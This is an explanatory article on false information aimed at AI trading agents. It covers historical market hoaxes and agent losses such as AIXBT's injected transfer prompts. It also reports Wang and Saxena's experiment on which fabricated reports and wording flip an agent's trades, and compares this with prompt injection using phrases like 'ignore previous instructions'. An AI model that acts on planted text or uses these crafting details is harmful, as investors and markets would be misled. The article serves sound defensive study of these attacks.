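# Misinformation and market manipulation aimed at AI research and trading agents

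## What do AI research agents do in financial markets, and why would anyone mislead them?

In finance, an AI research agent is a system built around a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that gathers financial information, draws a conclusion from it, and either recommends a trade or places one. Computers have traded for decades, but most older programs worked from prices and other numbers. A language model can also read text, so these agents use news stories, company filings and posts on X or Reddit as well. Because anyone can post on those sites, a person who wants to move a share price can now try to mislead the agents with false information, and an agent may trade on it before any human has reviewed the order.

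### From a headline to an order

Suppose a customer tells an agent to manage shares in a few American companies and to react to news about them. Each morning, the software around the model collects recent prices and trading volumes, and computes indicators from them, such as moving averages. It also collects text about each company, which it often shortens before passing it to the model. For example, it might reduce a long article to one line saying that a regulator has opened an inquiry into one of the companies. The model reads this line beside the figures, summarises the situation and predicts that the company's shares will probably fall. It then chooses how many to sell, say 40 of the customer's 100. Finally, the software either recommends the sale to the customer or sends the order to a broker.

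Two computer scientists at Texas A&M University, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write this procedure as a function:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here π is the agent, m is the day's market data and x is the text. The output is an action α (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares q, a take-profit price at which the agent cashes in a gain, and a stop-loss price at which the shares sell automatically to limit a loss. The attacker in their study cannot alter m. But x comes from news and social feeds, which they point out typically reach the agent with no filter for accuracy. The function has no separate input for who wrote a sentence or how the writer knew it, so an invented inquiry reaches the agent in the same form as a real one.

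Real designs vary a good deal in how much processing they do between input and output. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a companion study of 15 academic designs, Wang and Saxena (2026) describe systems that split the work among several model calls, which act as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. They also distinguish agents that trade from "alpha miners", which only look for signals that predict prices and often pass them to a trading agent. Their own test agent in the attack study is much simpler: 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive OpenAI model. They justify this design by its speed, because a team of model calls can spend minutes on one decision, and by then the advantage of having read the news has faded. That reasoning fits an agent that races to trade on headlines better than one that checks a retirement portfolio once a day.

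### Advice, orders and wallets

An advisory agent recommends trades but doesn't place them, so the damage from a false report depends on whether the person receiving the advice believes it. That person may find the advice hard to judge, because the agent's summary can present an anonymous post as a settled reason to sell. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes an advisory agent of this kind. Under the American broker's standard AI connection, the model can research and draft trades, but the client reviews and submits every order.

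A trading agent places orders itself and can lose any money it can reach through its account. Robinhood (2026), a broker popular with small investors, gives the agent access only to the money in a dedicated account. Robinhood has warned that agents can still misread instructions or act on stale data and may lose the full deposit, according to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*. An account that permits borrowing can lose more than its owner put in. Interactive Brokers prevents this in its autonomous mode by confining the agent to a separate partition funded with cash, with no borrowing or short selling. The broker warns on the same page that browser-based and similar agents that a client links outside this arrangement get full control of the account, "without any controls or limits".

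Whether an agent only advises or also trades often depends on a setting. Robinhood turns manual approval on by default and lets the customer turn it off at any time. Interactive Brokers requires at least ten approved trades of $100 or more over two weeks before a client can switch to autonomous trading. This requirement ensures that the client has used the system, but it doesn't test whether the agent would be misled by an invented headline.

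The potential losses are greatest when an agent controls a crypto wallet. Payments from the wallet are authorised with a private key, a secret number, and recorded on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). An agent with unrestricted use of the key can send everything in the wallet to a stranger, and on most blockchains no broker or bank can reverse the payment. A false report can therefore cause a permanent loss, rather than just a badly timed trade, by persuading the agent to pay the wrong address or buy a token that only its issuer can sell.

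### How a trade moves a price

Someone who buys a share profits if its price rises. A trader can profit from a fall by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and later buying the same number back to return to the lender. If the price has dropped, the trader keeps the difference, less a borrowing fee. If it has risen, the trader loses the difference, and the possible loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high the price can go.

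Liquidity is how much one can trade without moving the price much. Suppose sellers of a small stock are offering 300 shares at $10.00, 500 at $10.05 and 1,000 at $10.15. An agent that wants 1,500 shares at once has to buy all the shares at the two lower prices and 700 at $10.15. It pays $15,130, or about $10.09 a share. The nine cents above the expected $10.00 are called slippage. The order also has a price impact, because other traders can see that the latest trade was at $10.15. In the shares of a giant company, where thousands of shares may be on offer at nearly the same price, an order of that size would barely move the price.

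Manipulators exploit these mechanics in several well-known ways, all of them older than language models.

- A false report is an invented or altered piece of news that leads others to trade.
- In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator buys an asset, talks it up and sells it to those who believed the talk.
- Short-and-distort runs in the other direction: the manipulator sells short, spreads damaging falsehoods and buys back at the lower price.
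- Wash trading is trading with oneself or an accomplice, so that an asset looks busier than it is.
- Spoofing is placing orders that one means to cancel, to give an impression of demand or supply that does not exist.
- Front-running is trading ahead of an order that one knows or expects, to profit from the price change it will cause.

False reports and the talk that drives pump-and-dump and short-and-distort schemes reach an agent through the text it reads. Wash trading and spoofing distort market data, so they can mislead even an agent that ignores the news. Someone can front-run an agent without spreading any false information if they can guess its next order.

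### What the attacker stands to gain

For example, an attacker might target a small company whose shares trade at $20. The attacker borrows 5,000 shares and sells them for $99,500, an average of $19.90 each, because the sale pushes the price down slightly. The attacker then publishes a false report that police have arrested the chief executive. Agents and people who own the shares sell, and the price falls to about $18. The attacker buys 5,000 shares back for $90,500, an average of $18.10 each, and returns them to the lender. The profit is $9,000, less the borrowing fee. An hour later the company denies the story and the price recovers to $20. An investor whose agent sold at $18.50 would now have to pay $1.50 more per share to buy the shares back.

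The story only had to last until the attacker had bought the shares back, so even a convincing denial came too late to affect the profit. The victims' panicked selling also supplied the shares that the attacker needed to buy. In a pump-and-dump, the manipulator needs the victims to buy the shares at the higher price.

An attacker who already holds a position can profit from many kinds of mistaken decision, so Wang and Saxena count any change in the agent's action or share count, in either direction, as a success. The attacker they formally define is otherwise very weak, with a public account to post from but no capital and no knowledge of the agent's instructions or model. The lack of capital is hard to reconcile with the profit motive, because to earn the $9,000 a real attacker needs money, a broker willing to lend the shares, and enough traders reacting to shift the price. The trade also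 leaves a record at the broker, and regulators already treat this sort of scheme as market manipulation.

People in markets have always fallen for false reports too, but Wang and Saxena give several reasons why agents make the scheme more attractive. An autonomous agent trades without a person who might question a strange headline. Fabricated text now costs almost nothing to produce, and agents take in far more sources than a human trading desk can read. Many agents also read the same feeds with nearly identical instructions, so one post could push them all into the same trade at once.

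The argument depends most on that last point, since a single small account can't move prices. For ordinary customers, the evidence is mixed. By default, all of Robinhood's in-app agents can draw on the same dozens of market-data sources, and the company sells an $8-a-month add-on that tracks "emerging narratives from social chatter." But customers choose among several models and write their own strategies, and many will presumably leave manual approval on. Wang and Saxena's experiments use test agents, so they cannot establish how similar real accounts' decisions would be.

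### Instructions and evidence

Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for hiding instructions in something a language model reads, so that it follows the attacker instead of its operator. For example, a web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any AI system reading it to buy a particular token. The attack works when the model treats part of what it reads as an instruction. An agent that complies has broken its own rules, which gives developers something definite to train against and filter out.

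In information injection, the attacker places a false statement, with no instruction attached, where the agent will read it as evidence. The agent then acts on it by correctly following its operator's instructions. For example, an agent told to treat news as evidence and act on it is doing its job when it sells after a false report of the chief executive's arrest. Wang and Saxena distinguish this from prompt injection, which attacks the control plane, meaning the instructions and tools that govern the agent. Information injection attacks the data plane, the material that those instructions tell the agent to use. In their tests, false news changed decisions 62% of the time on average, compared with 14% for planted instructions.

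The two can overlap. Wang and Saxena describe an earlier experiment in which Rizvani and colleagues altered headlines with look-alike characters and hidden clauses that human readers were meant to miss. An information injection in the strict sense is an ordinary sentence, with nothing concealed, that an editor could read without noticing anything wrong.

Fresh news is worth most to a trader before everyone else has it, and a true story often begins with one outlet or one post. An agent that waits for confirmation therefore gives up part of the profit it was built to earn, and one that ignores news entirely no longer does the same job. Wang and Saxena argue that no defence based on content alone can distinguish a fabricated arrest report from a genuine one in the same form. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the text, such as who published it.

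This seems right for a bare one-line report, which contains so little to check. It is probably too strong for longer fabrications, which can contain a wrong date or a misnamed official that a careful reader would catch. How much waiting costs also depends on the customer. Somebody who plans to hold shares for twenty years loses little if the agent waits overnight before acting on a headline, and the dilemma is serious mainly for agents whose whole purpose is to react quickly.

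### How many agents are trading

During 2026, brokers went from announcing AI agents to offering them as ordinary products. On 31 March, the American online broker Public began rolling out agents that watch markets, move money and place trades (Public, 2026). These agents are closer to automated rules than to independent researchers. FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios* includes the company's assurance that there is "no independent decision-making" and sample instructions, such as buying protection against a fall in the stock market when the VIX, an index of expected volatility, reaches 25. If an instruction is vague, Public's system prompts the customer to specify which assets and how much money it covers before the agent goes live. A false headline could affect the VIX rule only by moving the market, because the rule doesn't use news as an input.

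Robinhood followed on 27 May with a separate account in which a customer's own AI agent could trade shares (Bloomberg, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). The agent connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs use outside services. This setup suited people with some technical skill, and on 29 September Robinhood announced agents inside its app for everyone else. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) put the potential audience at roughly 29 million customers, though Robinhood itself said the agents were "coming soon", and only to eligible customers in the United States.

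By then customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts, according to Robinhood. The company also said that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Most of these uses are unlikely to be trades, although Roberts reported them as agents "transacting". A use can be as simple as looking up a price, and 30 million a day is about 200 per account. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the 27 October earnings call that agentic accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The transcript puts total customer assets at nearly $400 billion, so agentic accounts held less than 0.1% of them.

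Interactive Brokers also came to allow autonomous trading, but more gradually. On 1 June it let clients draft trades in Anthropic's Claude and approve each one (Interactive Brokers, 2026). On 28 July it opened accounts to nearly any AI tool that supports MCP (Interactive Brokers, 2026). On 21 October it announced an autonomous mode, in which eligible clients could let a connected model submit trades by itself (Interactive Brokers, 2026). The company's product page still lists availability in the United States, Australia, Singapore and Britain as only planned.

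Crowdfund Insider's survey *A New Era of Trading* notes that the crypto exchange Coinbase announced a product called Coinbase for Agents in June. It also names the brokers Webull and eToro. Neither the survey nor Roberts gives a count of agents that control a wallet.

Rules for supervising AI agents in financial markets are unfinished. Wang and Saxena record that in June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about AI trading agents, some of them about herding, to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US market regulator. It is also unclear who would be liable for an agent's losses. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that a customer who follows one is in much the same position as someone who asked the internet or a friend.

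The account figures give a rough idea of how much money an attacker could hope to move. If the number of accounts had not grown much between September and late October, the average agentic account at Robinhood held about $1,700. The test agent in Wang and Saxena's attack study had $20,000 and traded roughly 80% of it on a false report. If a thousand average Robinhood accounts reacted as strongly to the same post, their orders would total about $1.3 million. That would be a negligible share of a day's trading in Apple, but it could exceed a very small company's normal daily trading. Interactive Brokers bars its autonomous agents from trading penny stocks, which are very low-priced shares, often in small companies.

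## Have false reports moved real markets, and have AI agents been among the victims?

False reports have moved real markets many times, twice by more than $100 billion within minutes. AI agents have also lost real money, but there appears to be no publicly proven case of one trading on planted misinformation. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks on trading agents are "not hypothetical" and cites two six-figure losses. In one, an attacker reportedly sent the agent commands through its control panel. In the other, the agent misjudged how many tokens it had just bought.

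### A forged press release

In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, was losing money on a short position in Emulex, a Californian technology company. He had sold 3,000 borrowed shares at about $80 each, and the price had since risen above $113. He used a college computer to email Internet Wire, a press-release distributor where he had recently worked, and asked it in Emulex's name to issue a statement. The statement claimed that the chief executive had resigned, that a reported profit was really a loss, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating the accounts.

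Internet Wire issued the release at 9:30 the next morning, 25 August. According to the SEC (2000), the crash came after a news service ran a headline about the release at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes the share price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, which cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was false. When trading resumed that day, the shares recovered fully and closed at $105.75.

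Jakob bought his 3,000 shares back just before the halt and made over $54,000, which implies a price of roughly $62. Minutes later he bought another 3,500 shares, which he sold after the weekend for a profit of more than $186,000. He earned over three times as much from the recovery as from the crash. Someone who knows that a report is false can profit from both the fall and the recovery, because they know the price will probably come back.

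Other investors lost $110 million, according to the SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001). That is more than 400 times what Jakob gained. The FBI arrested him within a week. He pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 44 months in prison. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) adds that he had to surrender about $353,000, including interest, and pay a penalty of $102,642.

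Jakob's false press release would probably still cause trading software to sell. When Wang and Saxena showed it to three current language models in a simulation, each sold its whole position.

### The hacked Associated Press account

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, reported two explosions at the White House and said President Obama was injured. Hackers had taken over the account, which had nearly 2 million followers. Within three minutes the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost $136.5 billion in value, according to Reuters data in Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The AP quickly said the report was false. Prices recovered within minutes, and the index ended the day 1.04% higher, according to IBTimes UK's *False Tweet Concerning White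 House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets*.

A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. In 2018 a grand jury indicted two of its alleged members for conspiracy and identity theft, and the Justice Department's *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy* lists the AP among their targets. The Washington Times (2018) reported that both men were still at large and that a third man had pleaded guilty to related crimes in 2016. The indictment was about hacking, and the announcement gives no indication that the group traded on the fall.

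Trading programs could already process news by then, although much more crudely than a language model can. Fortune (2013) described services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that gave the words in an article positive or negative scores, which trading programs then added up. Another company, Streambase, had let its clients feed tweets into their programs since 2009. Some programs therefore probably processed the false tweet, but observers disagreed about whether they started the selling.

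Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* attributed most of the selling to computers. It quoted Joe Saluzzi, a trader and well-known critic of high-speed trading, who argued that people would not have reacted this way. *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic* (Gambini, 2015) likewise reported that observers had identified the crash as computer-driven because of its speed.

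Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, disagreed. He told Fortune that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading algorithms respond to new data within milliseconds. He concluded that people had probably sold first and market-following programs had then joined in. Some news feeds for computers also left out Twitter. A provider quoted by the Press Herald considered tweets too noisy and too lacking in context.

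Hunsader's timing is better evidence than the speed of the crash. The speed can't show that software had read the tweet, because a program that sells when prices fall can act very quickly without access to the news. The 15-second gap counts against the fastest news-reading programs but doesn't rule out slower ones. What part automated readers played in 2013 remains unknown.

### Two crypto hoaxes from trusted channels

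On 13 September 2021 GlobeNewswire, a large press-release service, distributed an announcement that Walmart's online shops would accept the cryptocurrency litecoin from 1 October. Litecoin rose almost 30%, from $175.45 to $225.75, then fell back to $178, as Crawley (2021) reported for the news site CoinDesk. Walmart (2021) denied any relationship with Litecoin and any knowledge of the release, and GlobeNewswire told readers to disregard it.

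The Litecoin Foundation had shared the story on Twitter before the denial. It later said a member of its social media team had been "a little too eager", according to SlashGear's *Fake Walmart Litecoin Partnership Claim Briefly Pumps LTC* (2021). Anyone who checked with the other party to the supposed deal would have found apparent confirmation, even though the foundation knew only what was in the release. The litecoin blockchain couldn't have shown whether the story was true, because a plan to accept payments creates no transaction. SlashGear reported that day that the culprit was still unknown, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone since.

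On 9 January 2024, a hacker used the SEC's own X account to announce falsely that the regulator had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin, a decision investors were waiting for. Eric Council, a man from Alabama, had used a fake identity card to get a replacement SIM card for the phone number linked to the account. He received the password reset code and passed it to accomplices, one of whom posted the announcement.

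Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then fell to around $45,200 after the SEC disowned the post, according to Fortune (2025). Someone who bought at the peak and sold at the low after the denial would have lost almost 6%. The SEC did approve the funds the next day. Council was sentenced to 14 months in prison and forfeited $50,000, roughly what he admitted earning from SIM swaps, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account*.

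An agent that trusted only official accounts would have accepted this post. The account was genuine, and only the person using it was not.

### The tariff headline of April 2025

The largest swing of all may not have begun as a hoax. American shares had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs when, on 7 April 2025, a false headline announced that he might suspend them. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, reconstructed the morning in New York time:

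- **8:30.** A Fox News presenter asks Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answers only that the president will decide.
- **10:09.** Share prices start to climb.
- **10:11.** Hammer Capital, an X account with around a thousand followers, posts that Hassett said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.
- **10:13.** Walter Bloomberg, an X account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeats the claim. The television channel CNBC soon puts it on screen, and Reuters publishes a story that cites CNBC.
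- **10:33.** CNBC reports that the White House has called the story fake news.

The stock market's value swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures in Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). CNBC corrected itself and Reuters withdrew its story.

Nobody has publicly established where the headline came from. The market moved two minutes before the first known post, and Hammer Capital later said it had repeated a headline trading desks were already circulating. The financial news company Benzinga also carried the claim and blamed posts on X, according to 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs*. Someone may have invented the quotation to make money, or misreported Hassett's answer in a hurry. No charges appear to have followed.

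Walter Bloomberg's operators told The Wall Street Journal that they considered the headline credible "given the market movement". If the headline was already causing that movement, they treated an effect of the rumour as confirmation of it. An AI agent that receives prices and news as separate inputs could make the same mistake and count one rumour as two pieces of evidence.

There is little evidence about software's role that morning. People certainly took part, since traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering by 10:12.

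On 9 April, two days after the false claim, Trump announced a 90-day delay to some tariffs for all countries except China, which was close to what the claim had said. The post about bitcoin funds had also come true within a day. Traders believed both stories partly because they were already expecting something similar. An agent that checked only whether a report was plausible would have had good reason to accept either one.

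### Fake articles on investor sites

Famous hoaxes are a poor guide to how often false reports work, because failed ones rarely make the news. CU Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* describes a broader study that Austin Moss of the University of Colorado and Betty Liu of Indiana University published in December 2024. They analysed 125,475 articles from sites such as Seeking Alpha, where members of the public write about shares.

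Fake articles were most common in the days before a company announced its quarterly earnings, when investors pay close attention and are most uncertain about the results. Moss puts the greatest risk at three to four days before the announcement. Once the company had published its figures, the fakes no longer affected its share price. Fake articles also tended to be about companies with complicated accounts and little guidance about future results, where readers would find a false claim harder to check.

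One of the study's examples is Farmland Partners, an American property company. A false article in 2018 alleged that the company had fabricated 310% of its previous year's earnings, which would mean it had really made a loss. The shares fell by about 40% in a day. People behind the article had sold the shares short before it appeared, making this a real case of short-and-distort.

CU Boulder's summary doesn't explain how Moss and Liu decided which articles were fake, and the results depend heavily on that decision. Checking every claim in 125,475 articles by hand would be nearly impossible. If the researchers relied on wording, they would have misclassified some honest but vague articles and missed some careful lies. This could also affect their finding that 57% of fake articles discussed accounting, compared with 88% of genuine ones. Their finding that fakes stop working after an earnings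 announcement is easier to believe, because the announcement gives investors official figures to use instead.

Moss advises investors to compare surprising claims with the company's financial statements. An AI agent could do this in seconds, and it would be a useful check on a claim about last year's earnings, but not on a report that the chief executive resigned this morning. The Emulex release falsely claimed that the company's chief executive had resigned.

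### Two agents that lost money

AIXBT is an AI agent that publishes commentary on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025, it sent about 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, to an attacker. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values the loss at about $106,200. According to that entry, the attacker reportedly broke into the dashboard that operators used to control the agent and queued two fraudulent prompts telling it to transfer the money.

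The agent's maintainer, who goes by 0rxbt, called this a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent itself. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) raised the possibility that the attacker had manipulated the agent through social media posts, and noted that nobody had yet published a detailed technical account. The team then paused the dashboard, switched servers and replaced the keys, which gives the maintainer's version some support. In both versions, the attacker instructed the agent to send money rather than giving it a false report about a company or a market.

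The second agent, Lobstar Wilde, lost tokens in 2026 because of a software fault and a mistaken assumption. According to *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by its developer, who writes as pashpashpash, the agent was given a crypto wallet containing $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and sent it 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and gave it to people who begged for money online.

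Then a technical error made the agent's session unusable, and the builder had to start a new one. The agent could still read its old conversations, so it resumed giving money away, but it had never saved a note of the tokens it already owned. When a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus infection, the agent bought roughly $300 of the token and checked its balance only afterwards. It found 52 million tokens, assumed they all came from the new purchase, and sent them all to the stranger.

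The builder believes the story about the uncle was invented, but that lie can account for at most the $300 that the agent meant to give. The rest of the loss came from the missing balance. The lie may not explain even the $300, because the agent also gave money to beggars for amusement, and the builder describes no attempt to check whether their stories were true.

The usual figure of about $442,000 also overstates the loss. It is the number of tokens multiplied by their market price, but nobody could have sold that many at that price. The stranger sold them all within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor, probably because there was too little liquidity.

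### Why a proven case would be hard to find

To prove that planted news caused an agent's trade, an investigator would have to show that the report was false, that the agent read it before trading, and that the agent would have decided differently without it. A broker's records include the order but not necessarily what the model read. The agent's logs might include that, if its owner kept them. Even then, someone would have to rerun the same model on the same data without the false report to see what it would have decided.

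Few people have a reason to go to that trouble. Agentic accounts at Robinhood are small on average, and an owner who lost $100 on a bad trade might never learn that a false headline caused it. A firm that lost much more might prefer to keep quiet. AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde were unusually visible because both had a public following and made their payments on blockchains that anyone can inspect.

All five hoaxes above happened before Robinhood and its competitors began offering AI agents to ordinary customers in 2026, so they don't show how those agents would react. The absence of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that the agents are safe. Na and colleagues' attacks are not a proven case either, because they were run on past market data with no real money.

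## How far can one false report change an agent's decision?

One false report can reverse an AI agent's decision every time it appears, while another barely affects the same agent. To find out why, Wang and Saxena simulated roughly 10,000 decisions using past market data and no real orders. False information changed 62% of decisions on average, but the share depended heavily on what the report claimed, how the researchers worded it, and what the agent was already planning to do.

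### The experiment

The test agent considered one stock at a time. It received the market data, the news, and a summary of its cash and holdings. Its instructions were to follow trends, leaning towards buying when the price was above its recent moving averages and towards selling when it was below them.

Wang and Saxena first recorded the agent's baseline decision, made without any false content, for each of 15 American stocks. Most were from very large companies such as Apple and Microsoft, and a few were from smaller ones such as Lumentum, which makes optical components. The agent planned to buy five of the stocks and hold on the other ten, which meant doing nothing because it owned no shares.

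The researchers then added a false item to the news and asked the agent again. They wrote 25 such items and tried each one ten times on every stock, for 3,750 decisions. They used another 3,000 decisions to test planted instructions.

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question, and an experimenter could mistake this variation for the effect of a false report. To check, Wang and Saxena repeated the original question 150 times with no false content. The agent never changed its decision, so chance can't explain the changes that followed false reports. But this control added no text, so it doesn't show that the agent would have ignored a harmless extra paragraph.

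If the agent sells once after a particular report, it will probably sell the other nine times too, so the ten repeats add little evidence. All the decisions in the main test were also based on a single trading day. The test is therefore closer to a study of 15 cases than to a study of 3,750.

### What counts as a success

Wang and Saxena define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of runs in which the agent departs from its baseline decision:

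ASR(A, t, μ) = (1/R) × Σ 1[ π(m, x + A) ≠ π₀(m, x) ]

Here A is the false text, t is the stock and μ is the trading mode, such as cautious or aggressive. As before, m is the market data and x is the genuine text. The sum covers R repeated runs. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the decision with the false text differs from the baseline decision π₀, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the baseline decision is to hold a stock, and the agent buys in eight of ten runs with a false takeover report and holds in the other two, the attack success rate is 80%.

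An attack that made the agent buy 30 shares instead of 100 would therefore count as a success, but 95% of the successful attacks changed the action itself, for example from hold to sell. The others changed the size of the order by at least 67 shares.

A false report counts as successful if it changes the agent's decision, even in the wrong direction. Wang and Saxena measured how often changes went the wrong way in a separate test of invented events. Of 543 changed decisions, 474 were exactly what the false report was meant to cause. In another 60, bad news made the agent cancel a planned purchase but not sell. Only nine went the opposite way. Vague stories about a stock's reputation were much less predictable, and produced the intended action in only about half of the successful cases.

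The agent would presumably have reacted the same way if the reports had been true, so a high success rate isn't purely a sign of gullibility.

### Which claims worked

Specific invented events were the most effective kind of false information:

| False content | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific event, such as an executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| A made-up set of technical indicators | 64.8% |
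| Several invented sources that agree | 61.6% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| A vague claim about investors' mood | 50.7% |

Two of the 25 items changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every run. One reported that the chief executive had been arrested, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflating revenue. Treating each stock as one observation, Wang and Saxena calculate a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 100% for these items, so the rate across a wider range of companies could be somewhat lower than 100%.

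The 14% average for planted instructions is slightly too low, because a quarter of these tests tried to make the agent misuse tools it didn't have. Leaving them out raises the figure to 16.2%. Success also varied widely by company. Instructions worked more than half the time on Amazon and Nebius, a cloud computing company, but never on Apple. Wang and Saxena used simple commands such as "ignore previous instructions". Better-designed commands might work more often, so the gap doesn't prove that information injection is always the stronger method.

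The two categories also overlap slightly, because the one-sided selections of evidence included an instruction to consider nothing else. But without them, the average for false information would be about 64%, so they don't explain the gap.

The separate test of invented events, on the next trading day, covered 990 decisions across 22 kinds of event. Regulatory and legal news changed 67% of decisions on average, while stories about a stock's general reputation changed only 26%. Differences within a category could be even larger. A rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, but a report of an SEC investigation, one of the false claims in the Emulex hoax, changed 29%.

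False good news usually changed more decisions than the corresponding bad news. A report that earnings had beaten expectations changed 71% of decisions, compared with 22% for a report that they had fallen short. A friendly takeover rumour changed 78%, compared with 40% for a report that the government was blocking a merger. Wang and Saxena explain that the agent owned nothing, so good news could persuade it to buy, while bad news often just gave it another reason to do nothing.

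### What the agent already planned to do

The success rate of false information varied more between stocks than between kinds of false content, ranging from 34% on Microsoft to 87% on Amazon. This was partly because of the agent's baseline decisions. On average, false information changed 68% of planned holds and 48% of planned buys.

The invented indicators changed 91% of decisions to hold but only 12% of decisions to buy. Because they favoured buying, they could give the agent a reason to trade when it saw none, but they added little when its real indicators already justified buying. False reports of specific events worked in both situations, changing 69% of decisions to hold and 100% of decisions to buy.

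The agent had planned to hold both Microsoft and Amazon, so the baseline decision can't be the whole explanation. But the ranking of stocks probably reflects their price charts that day more than the companies themselves. In a test on a different date, the agent planned to buy Amazon and Tesla, which it had planned to hold in the main test.

The agent's trading mode also mattered. On five stocks, false reports changed 70% of decisions when Wang and Saxena told the agent to trade aggressively, and 28% when they told it to trade only with high confidence. In the cautious mode, false reports changed none of its decisions on the three stocks it had planned to hold, but still changed 70% on the two it had planned to buy. Caution kept the agent from starting a trade on weak evidence, but a false report could still make it drop a planned purchase.

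The experiment provides little evidence about panic selling by existing shareholders, which short-and-distort schemes rely on. When Wang and Saxena started the agent with shares, it planned to sell them whether they had gained or lost value, and false reports changed 0% of its decisions. The researchers rightly don't treat this as evidence of safety, since bad news could hardly change a decision to sell.

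In the main test, the agent had no shares to sell. Wang and Saxena interpret a decision to sell as opening a short position, although the agent's instructions describe selling only as a way to close an existing position. Interactive Brokers' autonomous mode forbids short selling, so if an agent in that mode owned no shares in a company, a false report of an arrest involving the company could at most stop the agent from buying shares.

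### Why a few words made such a difference

Wang and Saxena also took five false claims and changed one feature of the wording at a time. Removing the official source from the report of the chief executive's arrest cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, as did removing the words that presented it as breaking news. Adding a warning that the report was unconfirmed reduced success rates by 60–80%, while changing a report's length made little difference.

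They conclude that the agent responds to superficial signs of credibility, which anyone can add to a false report. But these signs are also useful evidence. A reader should take a report that names federal investigators more seriously than a bare rumour, because the detail is easier to check and more embarrassing to get wrong. The agent was wrong to give the detail so much weight without checking it.

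*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured a similar effect in a wider range of models, including some from 2026. The models estimated the probability of a statement about an everyday scene, then estimated it again after reading one new sentence. The prompt either presented the new sentence as something the model had learned or introduced it with "Someone said that". The "Someone said that" wording reduced the effect on the estimate by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points in 13 of 15 test configurations. The new information typically moved estimates by 16 to 29 points, so the models discounted hearsay only modestly.

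Even a modest drop in an agent's confidence in a report can completely reverse its trading decision, because the agent has to choose one action. For example, suppose an agent sells whenever it considers a report at least 60% likely to be true. If it gives 64% to a report with a named source and 58% to the same report without one, it will always sell on the first and never on the second. Wang and Saxena's agent may not calculate a probability, but a similar threshold would explain how its success rate could fall from 100% to 0%.

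The wording test is also small. The researchers tried each claim on only one stock, with five runs for each version, and the agent tends to repeat itself. Some of their edits changed the content as well as the style. In a report of an arrest, they removed a trading halt as a "source" detail, but a halt is a separate factual claim and a sign that something serious has happened, so the version without it was also milder news.

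Other results suggest that wording doesn't always matter this much. The sample takeover rumour Wang and Saxena publish is openly labelled as unconfirmed, yet friendly takeover rumours were among their most successful events. They also cite an experiment by Lu and Zhang in which false articles shifted AI forecasts by the same amount regardless of the claimed publisher. The safest conclusion is that a few words can decide the outcome when the agent is already close to changing its decision.

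### Reports about the wrong company

Most false reports failed to change the agent's decision when they named a different company from the one it was considering. Wang and Saxena showed the agent false reports about Apple, Tesla and Amazon while it was deciding about six other companies, and only 7% of its decisions changed.

The agent could avoid this mistake by comparing the name in the report with the name of the stock, since it had both. It had no similar way to check whether anybody had been arrested, which explains how it could be so careful about one part of a report but not another.

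Almost all the exceptions involved the chip company Nvidia. Reports about the other companies changed between 24% and 38% of decisions about Nvidia. Some of these changes may have been sensible, since serious news about Amazon, a large buyer of chips, could affect Nvidia's sales. Reports about Amazon also changed 29% of decisions about Google's parent company, Alphabet, which competes with Amazon in cloud computing. No decisions changed in the other 14 pairings.

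This provides only limited protection, because an attacker can easily name the right company in a report. The two most successful items didn't name a company, and the agent assumed they were about the stock it was considering. They were just as successful when Wang and Saxena added the correct name.

### A changed decision is not always a loss

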